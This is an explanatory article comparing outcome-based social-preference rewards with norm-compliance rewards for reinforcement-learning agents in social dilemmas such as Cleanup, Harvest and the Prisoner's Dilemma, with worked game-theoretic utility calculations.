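# Rewarding artificial agents for fair outcomes or for following group norms

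## Social dilemmas and two ways to reward an agent for being social

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent usually learns to raise its own reward, and groups of such agents often end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One remedy is to add a term to each agent's reward so that the agent also gains from treating the others well. Some of these terms depend on how payoffs are divided among the agents, an idea from economists' work on fairness. Others depend on whether an agent's conduct fits what its group approves of, an idea from the study of social norms. The two kinds of term are easy to confuse because they often favor the same act, but the difference shows when a group's standards change.

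### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by defecting, yet all do worse if everyone defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) includes an everyday case from the economist Robert Sugden. Two academics swap houses for a sabbatical, and each must decide whether to look after the other's house or to leave it in a mess, which is easier. Looking after the house is cooperation and leaving the mess is defection. With numbers attached, the situation becomes the best-known social dilemma, the Prisoner's Dilemma:

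| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row. Whatever the other player does, the row player gains a point by defecting (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The other player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies where no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total (6, compared with 5 when one player defects and 4 when both do), but it is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

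*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the desire to get 4 instead of 3 when the other player cooperates, and fear is the desire to avoid getting 1 when the other player defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both, but a game needs only one of them to count as a social dilemma. In larger groups, greed usually takes the form of free-riding, or benefiting from other people's cooperation without cooperating. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) gives the example of a person who pays no taxes but still uses the public services that taxes fund.

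### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Most cooperation, like keeping a house in order for a year, takes many choices. Researchers model such cases with a Markov game. At each time step, every agent sees part of the environment's state, and all the agents act at once. Their joint action and chance determine the next state and each agent's reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it sees. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the agent's long-run reward, in which later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

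In a game of this kind, no single action counts as cooperating or defecting. Leibo and colleagues illustrated this with Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. An observer learns little from one shot, so the researchers classified whole policies by how often the player fired. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma when the returns from its cooperative and defecting policies over full episodes satisfy the same inequalities as the table above.

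*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended that two-player definition to larger groups with a Schelling diagram, which plots what an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. The paper applied it to two games, Cleanup and Harvest, which much of the later research also uses.

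### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which someone has to make a sacrifice to provide what everyone uses. Five agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. The apples grow in a field some distance from a body of water, where waste builds up until it covers 40% of the surface. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level none grow at all. Each episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent clears some of the waste, which earns it no reward.

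Harvest is a commons problem, in which a shared resource survives only if its users limit what they take. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, but an apple regrows only if others remain nearby. With three or more apples nearby, an empty spot has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step, a wait of about 20 steps. With two neighbors the chance is 2%, and with one it is 0.5%, a wait of about 200 steps in an episode of 1,000. With none, the spot stays bare until the episode ends. A sustainable group picks from the dense patches and leaves the last apples unpicked.

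In both games, agents can also fine one another with a beam. A successful hit lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Fining can therefore deter free-riders, although the agent that fines gives up reward for a benefit that everyone shares.

Purely selfish learners do badly in both games. In Cleanup, an agent that leaves the field to clean gives up apples, and the agents that stay behind collect the apples its cleaning makes possible. In Harvest, the agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole reward at once, while the loss comes later and falls on everybody. Hughes and colleagues describe two obstacles. The agents have to arrive at a cooperative arrangement as a group, and each of them has to connect an immediate gain with a distant harm. Making that connection is hard for any trial-and-error learner because so much else happens between the gain and the harm.

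*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a faster implementation of these and other dilemmas. In its experiments, agents that learned only from their own rewards averaged a return of 0 in Clean Up (the same game under a slightly different name) and 67 in the open version of Harvest. When every agent received a common reward based on the whole group's earnings, the averages rose to 970 and 420. The paper's Schelling diagrams suggest that cooperation fails for different reasons in the two games. In Clean Up the reason is greed. It takes at least three cooperators to get apples growing, but once enough agents clean, another does better by not joining them. Harvest discourages cooperation through fear, since a single defector that strips the patches is enough to ruin the returns of the rest.

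A common reward has its own problems, which are reasons to work on the motives of the individual agent. An agent that receives the group's total cannot easily tell which of its own actions helped, and it gets the same reward if it does nothing. In Clean Up, the SocialJax agents did best, at 1,780, under an intermediate scheme in which each kept a larger share of its own reward. Hughes and colleagues add that rewards an agent did nothing to earn become a bigger problem as the group grows, and that the group's total may not be available in realistic settings, for instance for privacy reasons.

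More capable systems still struggle with these dilemmas. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, into versions of both games whose detailed rules the agents had to discover. In teams of five copies of one model, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and every team eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest game. The strongest model wrote about the dilemma in its notes but still depleted the resource or let others exploit it, so understanding a social dilemma does not seem to be enough to get a group out of it. However, the sample is small, with three episodes per model in each game, and the hidden rules add a difficulty that the original games lack.

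### Conventions, norms and expectations

Human groups do often escape social dilemmas, and norms are a large part of the usual explanation. A convention is simpler than a norm. It is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it persists because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. The standard example is driving on the right. Driving on the left would work equally well, but nobody wants to be the only one doing it. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account still shapes the discussion, treated a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Each convention is an equilibrium, so self-interest is enough to keep people following it.

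A norm is a shared division of behavior into approved and disapproved, usually backed by sanctions. Bicchieri stresses that following a norm, unlike following a convention, may go against a person's immediate interest. If everyone else pays their dues, I still save money by not paying mine. Sanctions can counter this incentive. A sanction is an act that shows disapproval of another agent and usually leaves that agent worse off. (Bicchieri also counts praise and status as positive sanctions, but research on learning agents mostly concerns the negative kind.) Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give the example of a car horn, which stings mainly because all drivers know that honking can be a rebuke.

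Fear of punishment cannot fully explain why people follow norms, since they often do so when nobody could catch them. In Bicchieri's account, following a norm depends on empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one should do. On this view, a person prefers to follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think one should. How many is enough varies from person to person.

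These beliefs can be wrong, and they can differ from what people privately think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Expectations can also collapse. In another of its examples, a large group of thieves moves into a strictly honest community. People stop expecting honesty from one another and eventually see no reason to be honest themselves.

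A norm of cooperation changes how players rank the outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players hold the right expectations, they rank mutual cooperation highest and cheating a cooperator below mutual defection. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but the norm doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect has no reason to cooperate alone.

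### Two agents that share

Designers bring these ideas into reinforcement learning through intrinsic reward, a term added to the reward an agent gets from its environment. Suppose an agent has picked ten apples, its neighbor has picked two, and the agent can give some of its apples to the neighbor.

One agent shares because of inequity aversion, a preference that lowers its utility when it earns less or more than others. Its intrinsic reward falls as the gap between the two totals grows, so giving away four apples, which leaves both agents with six, removes the penalty. A related design uses social value orientation (SVO), an angle that represents the weight an agent gives to others' payoffs relative to its own. Both are outcome-based social preferences, meaning that the added reward term depends only on how payoffs are distributed among the agents.

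Another agent hands over the same four apples because its group expects sharing. It has a norm-compliance reward, which depends on whether its behavior fits the group's norm. The resulting payoffs, including any gap in apples, don't directly affect this reward. If the group approved of giving away exactly one apple, the agent would give one.

An observer who saw only the handover could not tell the inequity-averse agent from the norm-following one. If the group comes to expect that each agent keeps what it picks, the inequity-averse agent goes on giving, since the gap still lowers its utility, while the norm-following agent stops, provided it notices the change. The group might instead decide that whoever cleaned the river deserves more apples. A reward based only on payoffs cannot reflect that rule, because it treats an agent that cleaned all morning the same as one that slept if each has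 two apples.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norms says that social preferences "should not be conflated with social norms". It describes a social preference as a stable disposition toward a principle fixed from outside, and norms as solutions that particular groups have reached. The distinction is not always so clear. In some economic models, a person's fairness depends on whether they expect others to be fair too, so empirical expectations play a role. But these models leave out normative expectations, because the modeler decides in advance what counts as fair. A group's norm may also require equal shares, and then the reward for fair outcomes and the reward for following norms will coincide for as long as the norm lasts.

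The two kinds of agent also need different information. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that existing agents with outcome-based preferences usually read their co-players' rewards directly, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Their own method has each agent estimate those rewards from what it sees the others do. A norm-following agent needs to know what its group approves. Vinitsky and colleagues let their agents learn this from a public record of who sanctioned whom. The agents get an intrinsic reward for sanctioning as the group does, and they learn to comply from being punished. Either kind of information can be missing or misleading when an agent meets partners it has never played with.

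These rewards can be compared on whether they produce cooperation in games like Cleanup and Harvest, where selfish learners fail, and on whether they let an agent adjust when its group, or a new set of partners, comes to expect something else. Adjusting is not always an improvement, because many human norms are inefficient, unpopular or discriminatory, and an agent rewarded for fitting in would have reason to follow those too.

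## The reward functions compared on one game

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section is convenient for comparing these rewards. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. An added reward term turns these payoffs into utilities, and the player chooses as though the utilities were the payoffs.

If players would rather cooperate with a cooperator than defect against one, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If they would also rather cooperate with a defector than defect against one, cooperation is a dominant strategy (the better choice whatever the other player does), and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

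### Inequity aversion

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave inequity aversion its standard formula. For two players it is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here U is a player's utility, x is its own payoff and y is the other player's. The expression max(y − x, 0) is how far the player is behind, or zero if it is not behind. The player loses α utility for each point it is behind and β for each point it is ahead. With more players, the formula averages these gaps over all co-players. It ignores inequality among the co-players.

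Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With a β of 1, they would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. There is no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25.

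In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equal outcomes keep their original values of 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator is 3 points ahead and gets 4 − 3β. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium once β is at least 1/3. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 1 − 3α, which is always less than 2, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however strong the aversion is.

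The first condition does not depend on α, but a larger α makes cooperating riskier. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is the better choice only if p is at least (1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β). When α and β are both 0.5, the player has to be at least 83% sure that the other will cooperate, and raising α to 2 increases this to 93%.

Cooperation is even more fragile in larger groups. Fehr and Schmidt analyze a game in which each of *n* players can contribute money to a public good, and every dollar contributed returns *a* dollars to each player, with *a* below 1. A player for whom *a* + β is less than 1 never contributes. If there are more than *a*(*n* − 1)/2 such players, nobody contributes, even if everyone else cares a great deal about fairness. In a group of four with a return of 0.4, one such player is enough to prevent all contributions.

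Letting players punish each other reverses the effect of α. Suppose that after both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma have chosen, each can give up 0.2 points for every point it takes from the other. A cooperator facing a defector has 1 point, and the defector has 4. The cooperator can give up 0.75 points to take 3.75 from the defector, which leaves both with 0.25. It prefers this if its α is above 0.25, and a defector who expects this would have done better to cooperate. In the public goods game with punishment, Fehr and Schmidt show that a single player who is averse enough to both kinds of inequality can keep a group of selfish players contributing, although an equilibrium with no contributions also exists.

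### Social value orientation

The simplest version of social value orientation is a weighted sum of payoffs. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) explains where the angle comes from. A person puts one weight on their own payoff and another on the other person's, scaled so that the squares of the two weights add up to 1. Each pair of weights is then a point on a circle, which an angle θ identifies:

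U = x · cos θ + y · sin θ

A player at 0° counts only its own payoff, a player at 45° counts both payoffs equally, and a player at 90° counts only the other's. With several co-players, y is their average payoff, as it is for the learning agents in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023).

A player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. A player with this utility cooperates when 2 sin θ is at least cos θ, which means tan θ is at least 1/2 and θ is at least about 27°. Beyond that angle cooperation is dominant, so two such players cannot get stuck in mutual defection. But such a player also keeps cooperating with a defector, earning 1 point to the defector's 4 each round, because its utility gives it no reason to stop.

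Averaging over co-players weakens the motive to contribute in larger groups. In the group of four with a return of 0.4, contributing a dollar costs a player 60 cents. The other three gain $1.20 in total, but their average rises by only 40 cents. The player contributes only if tan θ is at least 1.5, or θ is at least about 56°. An agent at 45°, which is meant to care about others as much as itself, would free-ride.

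The same angle can also describe different agents in different papers. Mohamed and colleagues add the weighted sum to the agent's own reward instead of replacing that reward, so the agent's own payoff counts twice. If the added term has a weight of 1, an agent at 45° weights its own payoff at 1.71 and the other agent's at 0.71. That agent defects in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treated the angle as a target:

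U = x − w · |θ* − arctan(y/x)|

Arctan(y/x) converts the actual payoffs into an angle, which is 45° when they are equal. θ* is the agent's target angle, the vertical bars give the distance between the two angles, and w is the weight of the penalty for missing the target. With a target of 45°, the agent incurs no penalty when both players do the same thing. If only one defects, the defector's angle is 14° and the cooperator's is 76°, so both miss the target by 31°, or 0.54 radians, and lose 0.54w. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once w reaches about 1.85, and mutual defection remains one for any w. An inequity-averse player whose α and β both equal 0.18w would behave the same way, and McKee and colleagues compare their 45° agents to earlier inequity-averse ones.

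With a target of 90°, by contrast, being exploited brings the agent closer to its target, so the same w of 1.85 makes cooperation dominant. The agent is then as exploitable as one rewarded with the weighted sum. A large enough w makes the agent cooperate even with a defector only if the target is above about 60°.

The penalty also depends on the ratio between payoffs, whereas inequity aversion depends on the difference. If every payoff in the game were ten times larger, the threshold for β would still be 1/3, but w would have to be ten times larger. McKee and colleagues chose w by trial for each of their games (0.2 in a version of Harvest and 0.1 in Cleanup). *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) instead used the weighted sum, whose weights don't have to be adjusted to the size of the payoffs.

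Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in one formula:

U = (a · x^ρ + (1 − a) · y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on the player's own payoff, and lowering ρ makes inequality matter more. If a is 0.5 and ρ is 1, utility is the average of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 2 and the unequal outcomes 2.5, so cooperation is dominant. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, utility approaches the lower of the two payoffs. The unequal outcomes are then worth 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In this game, cooperation stops being dominant as ρ falls past zero. A designer using this formula has to choose between an agent that defectors can exploit and one that can get stuck in mutual defection.

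### The cost of breaking a norm

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, proposed a utility that depends on what a person does as well as on what they earn:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ · N(a)

In this formula a is an action, π(a) is the money it brings and V is the value the person places on that money. N(a) is the group's shared judgment of the action, from −1 for very inappropriate to +1 for very appropriate. The number γ is how much the person cares about acting appropriately. Because N applies to actions, two actions that lead to the same payoffs can have different ratings. (In some other economic models of norm-following, people rate outcomes for appropriateness instead, which makes the contrast with social preferences less sharp.)

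Suppose the norm is "always cooperate", with a rating of +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, and let V be the payoff itself. Defecting then reduces the player's approval term by a penalty k = 2γ. Defecting always raises the player's payoff by 1 point, so cooperation is dominant once k is at least 1, and a defector can exploit this player too.

A more forgiving norm is "do not defect against a cooperator". The player loses k for defecting against a cooperator but nothing for defecting against a defector. Mutual cooperation is again an equilibrium once k is at least 1, but so is mutual defection. The player cooperates if it estimates at least a 1/k probability that the other will cooperate, which is 50% when k is 2. Whether defectors can exploit a norm-following agent therefore depends on both what the norm requires and how large k is.

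A rating of the player's action alone cannot express this second norm, since the right action depends on what the other player does. Krupka and Weber avoided the problem by studying dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no choice to make. Bicchieri's formula from 2006 does allow for it. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, give it in a form equivalent to

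Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · (the largest value of πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), or 0 if no value is positive)

Here s is the set of all the players' chosen strategies, πᵢ(s) is player i's payoff, and kᵢ is how sensitive player i is to the norm. Player j is the one who breaks the norm, s₋ⱼ is what everybody except j does, and Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm requires of j in that case. Player m can be anyone other than j. The formula subtracts what m actually earned from what m would have earned if j had complied. The maximum covers only cases in which the norm requires something of j. A player's utility is therefore its payoff minus kᵢ times the biggest loss that a violation causes to anyone but the violator.

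*The Rules We Live By*, the chapter in which Bicchieri set out the formula, applies it to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a norm of cooperating with cooperators. With the payoffs used here, defecting against a cooperator lowers the victim's payoff from 3 to 1. The defector's utility is therefore 4 − 2k. The victim's is 1 − 2k, because k also measures how much a player dislikes being the victim of a violation. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once k is at least 1/2, and mutual defection remains one.

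The table gives the row player's utility under each reward:

| Reward | Both cooperate | Cooperates, other defects | Defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | 1 − 3α | 4 − 3β | 2 |
| SVO, weighted sum | 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ | cos θ + 4 sin θ | 4 cos θ + sin θ | 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ |
| SVO, 45° target | 3 | 1 − 0.54w | 4 − 0.54w | 2 |
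| Norm: always cooperate | 3 | 1 | 4 − k | 2 − k |
| Norm: do not defect against a cooperator | 3 | 1 | 4 − k | 2 |
| Bicchieri's formula | 3 | 1 − 2k | 4 − 2k | 2 |

The rows for inequity aversion and Bicchieri's formula are identical if α and β both equal 2k/3. We could not distinguish those two players by their choices in this game, even though one cares about equal payoffs and the other about a norm. Bicchieri's formula is also a partial exception to the idea that a norm-compliance reward ignores payoffs. The norm determines whether there is a violation and the payoffs determine the size of the penalty, so a violation that harms nobody carries no penalty. Under Krupka and Weber's formula, a harmless violation can still carry one.

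One advantage of a fixed violation cost is that it doesn't have to increase with group size. In the public goods game with a return of 0.4, a player who keeps a dollar instead of contributing it gains 60 cents, so a violation cost worth 60 cents is enough whether the group has four members or forty. *The Rules We Live By* similarly argues that in a large, anonymous group where one person's contribution makes little difference, a benevolent person may stop cooperating, but a norm follower has no such reason to stop.

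### Three meanings of "norm-compliance reward"

The violation cost k is internal to the agent. It is easy to confuse with two other things that give agents different reasons to cooperate.

One approach is a penalty imposed from outside, such as the fines in Cleanup and Harvest. If a defector has a probability q of receiving a fine of f points, defecting no longer gives a higher expected reward once q times f reaches 1. With a fine of 50 points, a 2% chance is enough. This works on a purely selfish agent and needs no intrinsic reward, but the agent will defect whenever it learns that nobody is likely to punish it.

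An internal cost still applies when nobody is watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave this kind of cost to agents that have to work out what the norms are. For a single possible norm, their reward is

R′ = R − P · C · v

R is the reward from the environment, v is 1 if the agent violates the norm and 0 otherwise, and C is the internal penalty for a violation. P is the probability the agent assigns to the norm being in force. The full formula adds up these expected penalties over every set of norms the agent considers possible. If the norm is "always cooperate" and C is 2, the agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma as long as it thinks the norm is at least 50% likely to be in force.

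Vinitsky and colleagues reward an agent for punishing the behavior its group disapproves of. This reward changes none of the utilities in the table. Suppose the bonus is larger than what the agent loses by punishing. If the group disapproves of defection, the agent will punish defectors, which gives its co-players a selfish reason to cooperate. The agent itself has no such reason unless others would punish it for defecting, so among agents that never punish, it could defect as freely as a selfish agent. If the group disapproved of cooperation, the same bonus would lead the agent to punish cooperators.

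The internal cost is the most similar of the three to inequity aversion and SVO, because it directly changes how much an agent values its own cooperation. A reward for sanctioning changes other agents' incentives, so its effect depends much more on how many agents in the group have it.

### What each reward has to observe

Inequity aversion needs each co-player's payoff separately, while both forms of SVO use only the average. Suppose an agent has 6 points and its two co-players have 2 and 10. The co-players' average is also 6, so an SVO agent with a 45° target detects no inequality. An inequity-averse agent loses utility both for being ahead of one co-player and for being behind the other.

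None of these rewards uses information about who did what. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, the utility function formally takes the state of the environment, the agent's observation and its action as inputs, but it depends almost entirely on the list of rewards.

Fehr and Schmidt point out that people can act on inequity aversion without seeing anyone's final earnings. If they know the rules that turn choices into payoffs, they can predict each person's payoff from how they expect others to behave. An agent learning a game from scratch does not know those rules. Hughes and colleagues therefore let each agent see every player's reward at each step, smoothed over time because players earn rewards at different moments.

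Besides privacy, there are other reasons to avoid publishing rewards outside a simulation. Vinitsky and colleagues note that a designer may want to change an agent's reward function without disturbing the rest of the system. The reward function may also be a trade secret, and human participants have no reward signal to publish. Information about disapproval, however, is available even in groups that include both humans and artificial agents. For example, a human driver can honk at a self-driving car.

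Norm-based rewards also require information that can be hard to get or interpret. Krupka and Weber asked people to rate each possible action and paid them for matching other people's ratings, which encouraged them to report the shared view rather than their own. This method is practical for a laboratory game but not for an agent in a new environment. Vinitsky and colleagues give their agents a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, showing the situation and whether the agent punished. They count a decision not to punish as approval. This is a strong assumption, since a driver who doesn't honk may not have noticed anything wrong, or may want to avoid a confrontation.

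Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents need neither rewards nor sanctions. They infer norms by watching others for behavior that self-interest would not explain, such as leaving the last apples on a tree. The accuracy of the inference depends on how well the agent can predict what others would do without the norm. Bicchieri's formula requires the most information, since an agent would have to know both the norm and how much each violation harms the others.

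### When expectations change and payoffs do not

A group could stop expecting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma while the payoffs stay the same. Its members might no longer believe that others will cooperate (a change in empirical expectations), or no longer believe that others think people should cooperate (a change in normative expectations). The reward functions respond differently to these two changes.

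Bicchieri's 2006 formula has no separate term for either, because it applies only when people already hold the expectations that support the norm. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a later version that includes them:

U = m − k · d · H

Here m is the player's material payoff and k is again its sensitivity to the norm. The switch d is 1 if the player believes that all the others will follow some rule of behavior. Otherwise d is 0, and the player cares only about its own material payoff. H grows as co-players receive less than they expected, and what they expected depends on which actions the player thinks the group considers appropriate.

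| Reward | Fewer others expected to cooperate | Fewer others believed to approve of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | No term changes | No term changes |
| SVO, either form | No term changes | No term changes |
| Krupka and Weber | No term changes | N changes |
| Bicchieri and Sontuoso | d can fall to 0 | H changes |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | P falls | P changes only if behavior does |
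| Reward for sanctioning as the group does | No term changes | Predicted disapproval changes once sanctions do |

In a game with two equilibria, an inequity-averse player's choice depends on what it expects others to do, even if its reward function stays the same. With α and β at 0.5, the player cooperates when it is 90% sure that the other player will cooperate and defects when it is only 70% sure. Bicchieri and Sontuoso argue that models of inequity aversion cannot account for preferences that depend on beliefs, such as being nice to others only if one believes they will be nice in return. They are right about preferences, since the player's preferences are the same in both cases and only its choice changes. An agent that stops cooperating when its partners do has therefore not necessarily learned a norm.

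A better test would hold the other player's behavior fixed and change only what the group approves. Suppose the other player is certain to cooperate. An inequity-averse player with a β of 0.5 cooperates, and so does a player with Krupka and Weber's utility function and a γ of 1, if the group rates cooperating +1 and defecting −1. Suppose the group then comes to see defection as acceptable, and the ratings change to 0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The inequity-averse player still cooperates, but the norm follower defects because its penalty for defecting has dropped from 2 to 0.5, less than the 1 point that defecting gains.

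The norm-based rewards lead to different behavior in the opposite case, where everyone still approves of cooperation but nobody expects it any more. The ratings in Krupka and Weber's formula don't change, so a player following "always cooperate" keeps cooperating and gets exploited. With Bicchieri and Sontuoso's utility, d falls to 0 and the player defects. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent would also start defecting as P fell, because they define whether a norm is in force by how often agents comply with it. That protects the agent from exploitation, but a spell of bad behavior could end a norm that everyone still supports.

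A designer could also make an outcome-based reward respond to expectations. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that people judge fairness against a reference outcome, which comes from social comparison. They chose equal shares as the reference because laboratory participants enter as equals and get their roles at random. A designer could use a different reference, such as one that gives a larger share to whoever cleaned the river. But if that reference followed the group's changing views, the agent would need to learn what the group considers fair, and its reward would no longer depend only on how payoffs are distributed.

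## What theory says about choosing among conventions

A reward can make cooperation worthwhile for an agent without determining how to cooperate. Often several arrangements would work, but the agents do badly unless they all choose the same one. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem because it has only one way to cooperate.

### Arrangements that are equally fair

Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each gets 1 if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria. The drivers' payoffs are always equal, so inequity aversion doesn't change their utilities. A driver with a social value orientation (SVO) and a weighted-sum utility multiplies every payoff by cos θ + sin θ, which is 1.41 when θ is 45°. This makes avoiding a crash more valuable without favoring either side of the road.

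Careful reasoning doesn't break the tie either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on conventions describes how the economists Harsanyi and Selten tried to work out from rationality alone which equilibrium players will choose. In a symmetrical game like this one, their theory has each player choose at random, so the drivers would fail to coordinate half the time.

The public goods game has a similar problem. Suppose that four players have $20 each, that every dollar contributed returns 40 cents to each player, and that all four have a β of at least 0.6. If the other three give $10 each, a player who gives $9 gains 60 cents but ends up a dollar ahead of everyone else, which lowers its utility by at least as much. Giving $11 costs the player 60 cents and also puts it behind. Its best choice is therefore $10. The same calculation works for any other amount, so players like these can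 sustain any common contribution level, as Fehr and Schmidt show. Each player ends up with $20 if nobody contributes, $26 if everyone gives $10, and $32 if everyone gives everything. The players have equal amounts in each of these outcomes. They would all prefer the last one, but none has a reason to move toward it alone.

If the others give different amounts, a player following the formula does best to match the lowest. For example, if the others give $5, $10 and $15, the player does best to give $5. Giving a sixth dollar would cost it 60 cents and leave it with less than the lowest contributor, which outweighs the benefit of narrowing its lead over the other two. If four such players started at different levels and each responded to the others' last contributions, they would all end up at the lowest starting level.

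This is probably a bigger problem for designers than for human groups. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have a lower one, so only 2.56% of random groups of four would consist entirely of such high-β people. A designer can give every agent a high β, which leaves the problem of which level the agents settle on.

Fehr and Schmidt suggest a way to choose in the version of the game with punishment. They argue that full contribution is a natural focal point because it is the only outcome that is both symmetric and efficient. This argument is plausible for people who think about the game as a whole, but it relies on what stands out to the players, which is not part of the utility formula. An agent that only reacts to past contributions would not reason this way.

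A norm can specify how much to contribute. If the norm is "contribute $10" and each dollar short carries a violation cost worth more than 60 cents, every player gives $10, whatever the others do. Inequity-averse players don't need this violation cost once they all expect contributions of $10, because their aversion to getting ahead is enough to keep them there. However, the norm may specify a poor level. Under this one, each player earns $6 less than if everyone contributed fully.

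### When each agent prefers a different arrangement

The Stanford entry also describes a game in which two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Dinner together is worth 2 to the person whose favorite they choose and 1 to the other. If they go to different restaurants, both get 0. Either restaurant is an equilibrium for selfish players. The table shows how two social preferences change a player's utility:

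| Reward | Together at own favorite | Together at the other's favorite | Apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 − β | 1 − α | 0 |
| SVO, weighted sum at 45° | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0 |

Inequity aversion can prevent coordination here. A player with a strong dislike of being behind (an α above 1) would rather eat alone than at the other's favorite restaurant, because eating apart leaves them equal. It therefore goes to its own favorite whatever the other does. Two such players always end up apart with 0 each, although either restaurant would have given both a higher payoff. If only one player is like this, the other does best to give in, and the first gets its favorite. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 10% of people have an α of 4 and another 30% have an α of 1, which would make them indifferent between giving in and eating alone.

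At an SVO of 45°, the conflict disappears because each player values the two restaurants equally. But like the drivers, the players then have two equally good options and no way to choose. Beyond 45°, each prefers the other's favorite, and they may go to different restaurants because both tried to be generous.

### Norms as shared signals

If the two selfish diners choose independently, they can reach an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favorite with probability 2/3. They then meet four times in nine, and each averages 2/3 of a point, less than a player would get by always meeting the other at the other's favorite. They do much better by following a coin toss they can both see, with heads for one restaurant and tails for the other. Each then averages 1.5 points, and neither gains by ignoring the coin as long as the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium,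 in which each player gets a recommended action from a shared signal and has an interest in following it if the others follow theirs.

Conventions can work in the same way. In Lewis's full definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people want everyone to follow the convention as long as all but one do. They would also want everyone to follow some rival convention if nearly everyone followed that one instead.

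Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, compares a norm to a choreographer who gives each player an instruction. The instruction can depend on facts that don't affect the payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, two contestants want the same territory, and each can fight or give way. If the territory is worth 8 points and an injury subtracts 10, contestants who cannot tell their roles apart each fight with probability 80% in the only symmetric equilibrium, and they average 0.8 points. Under the rule that whoever arrived first fights and the other gives way, nobody gets hurt, and the average rises to 4 points if each contestant is equally likely to arrive first.

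A norm can also coordinate people unfairly. In another of Gintis's examples, the rule is that the man always decides where a couple goes. If both believe this rule is in force, each does best to follow it, so the belief comes true. The couple always go to the same place, but it is never the woman's first choice.

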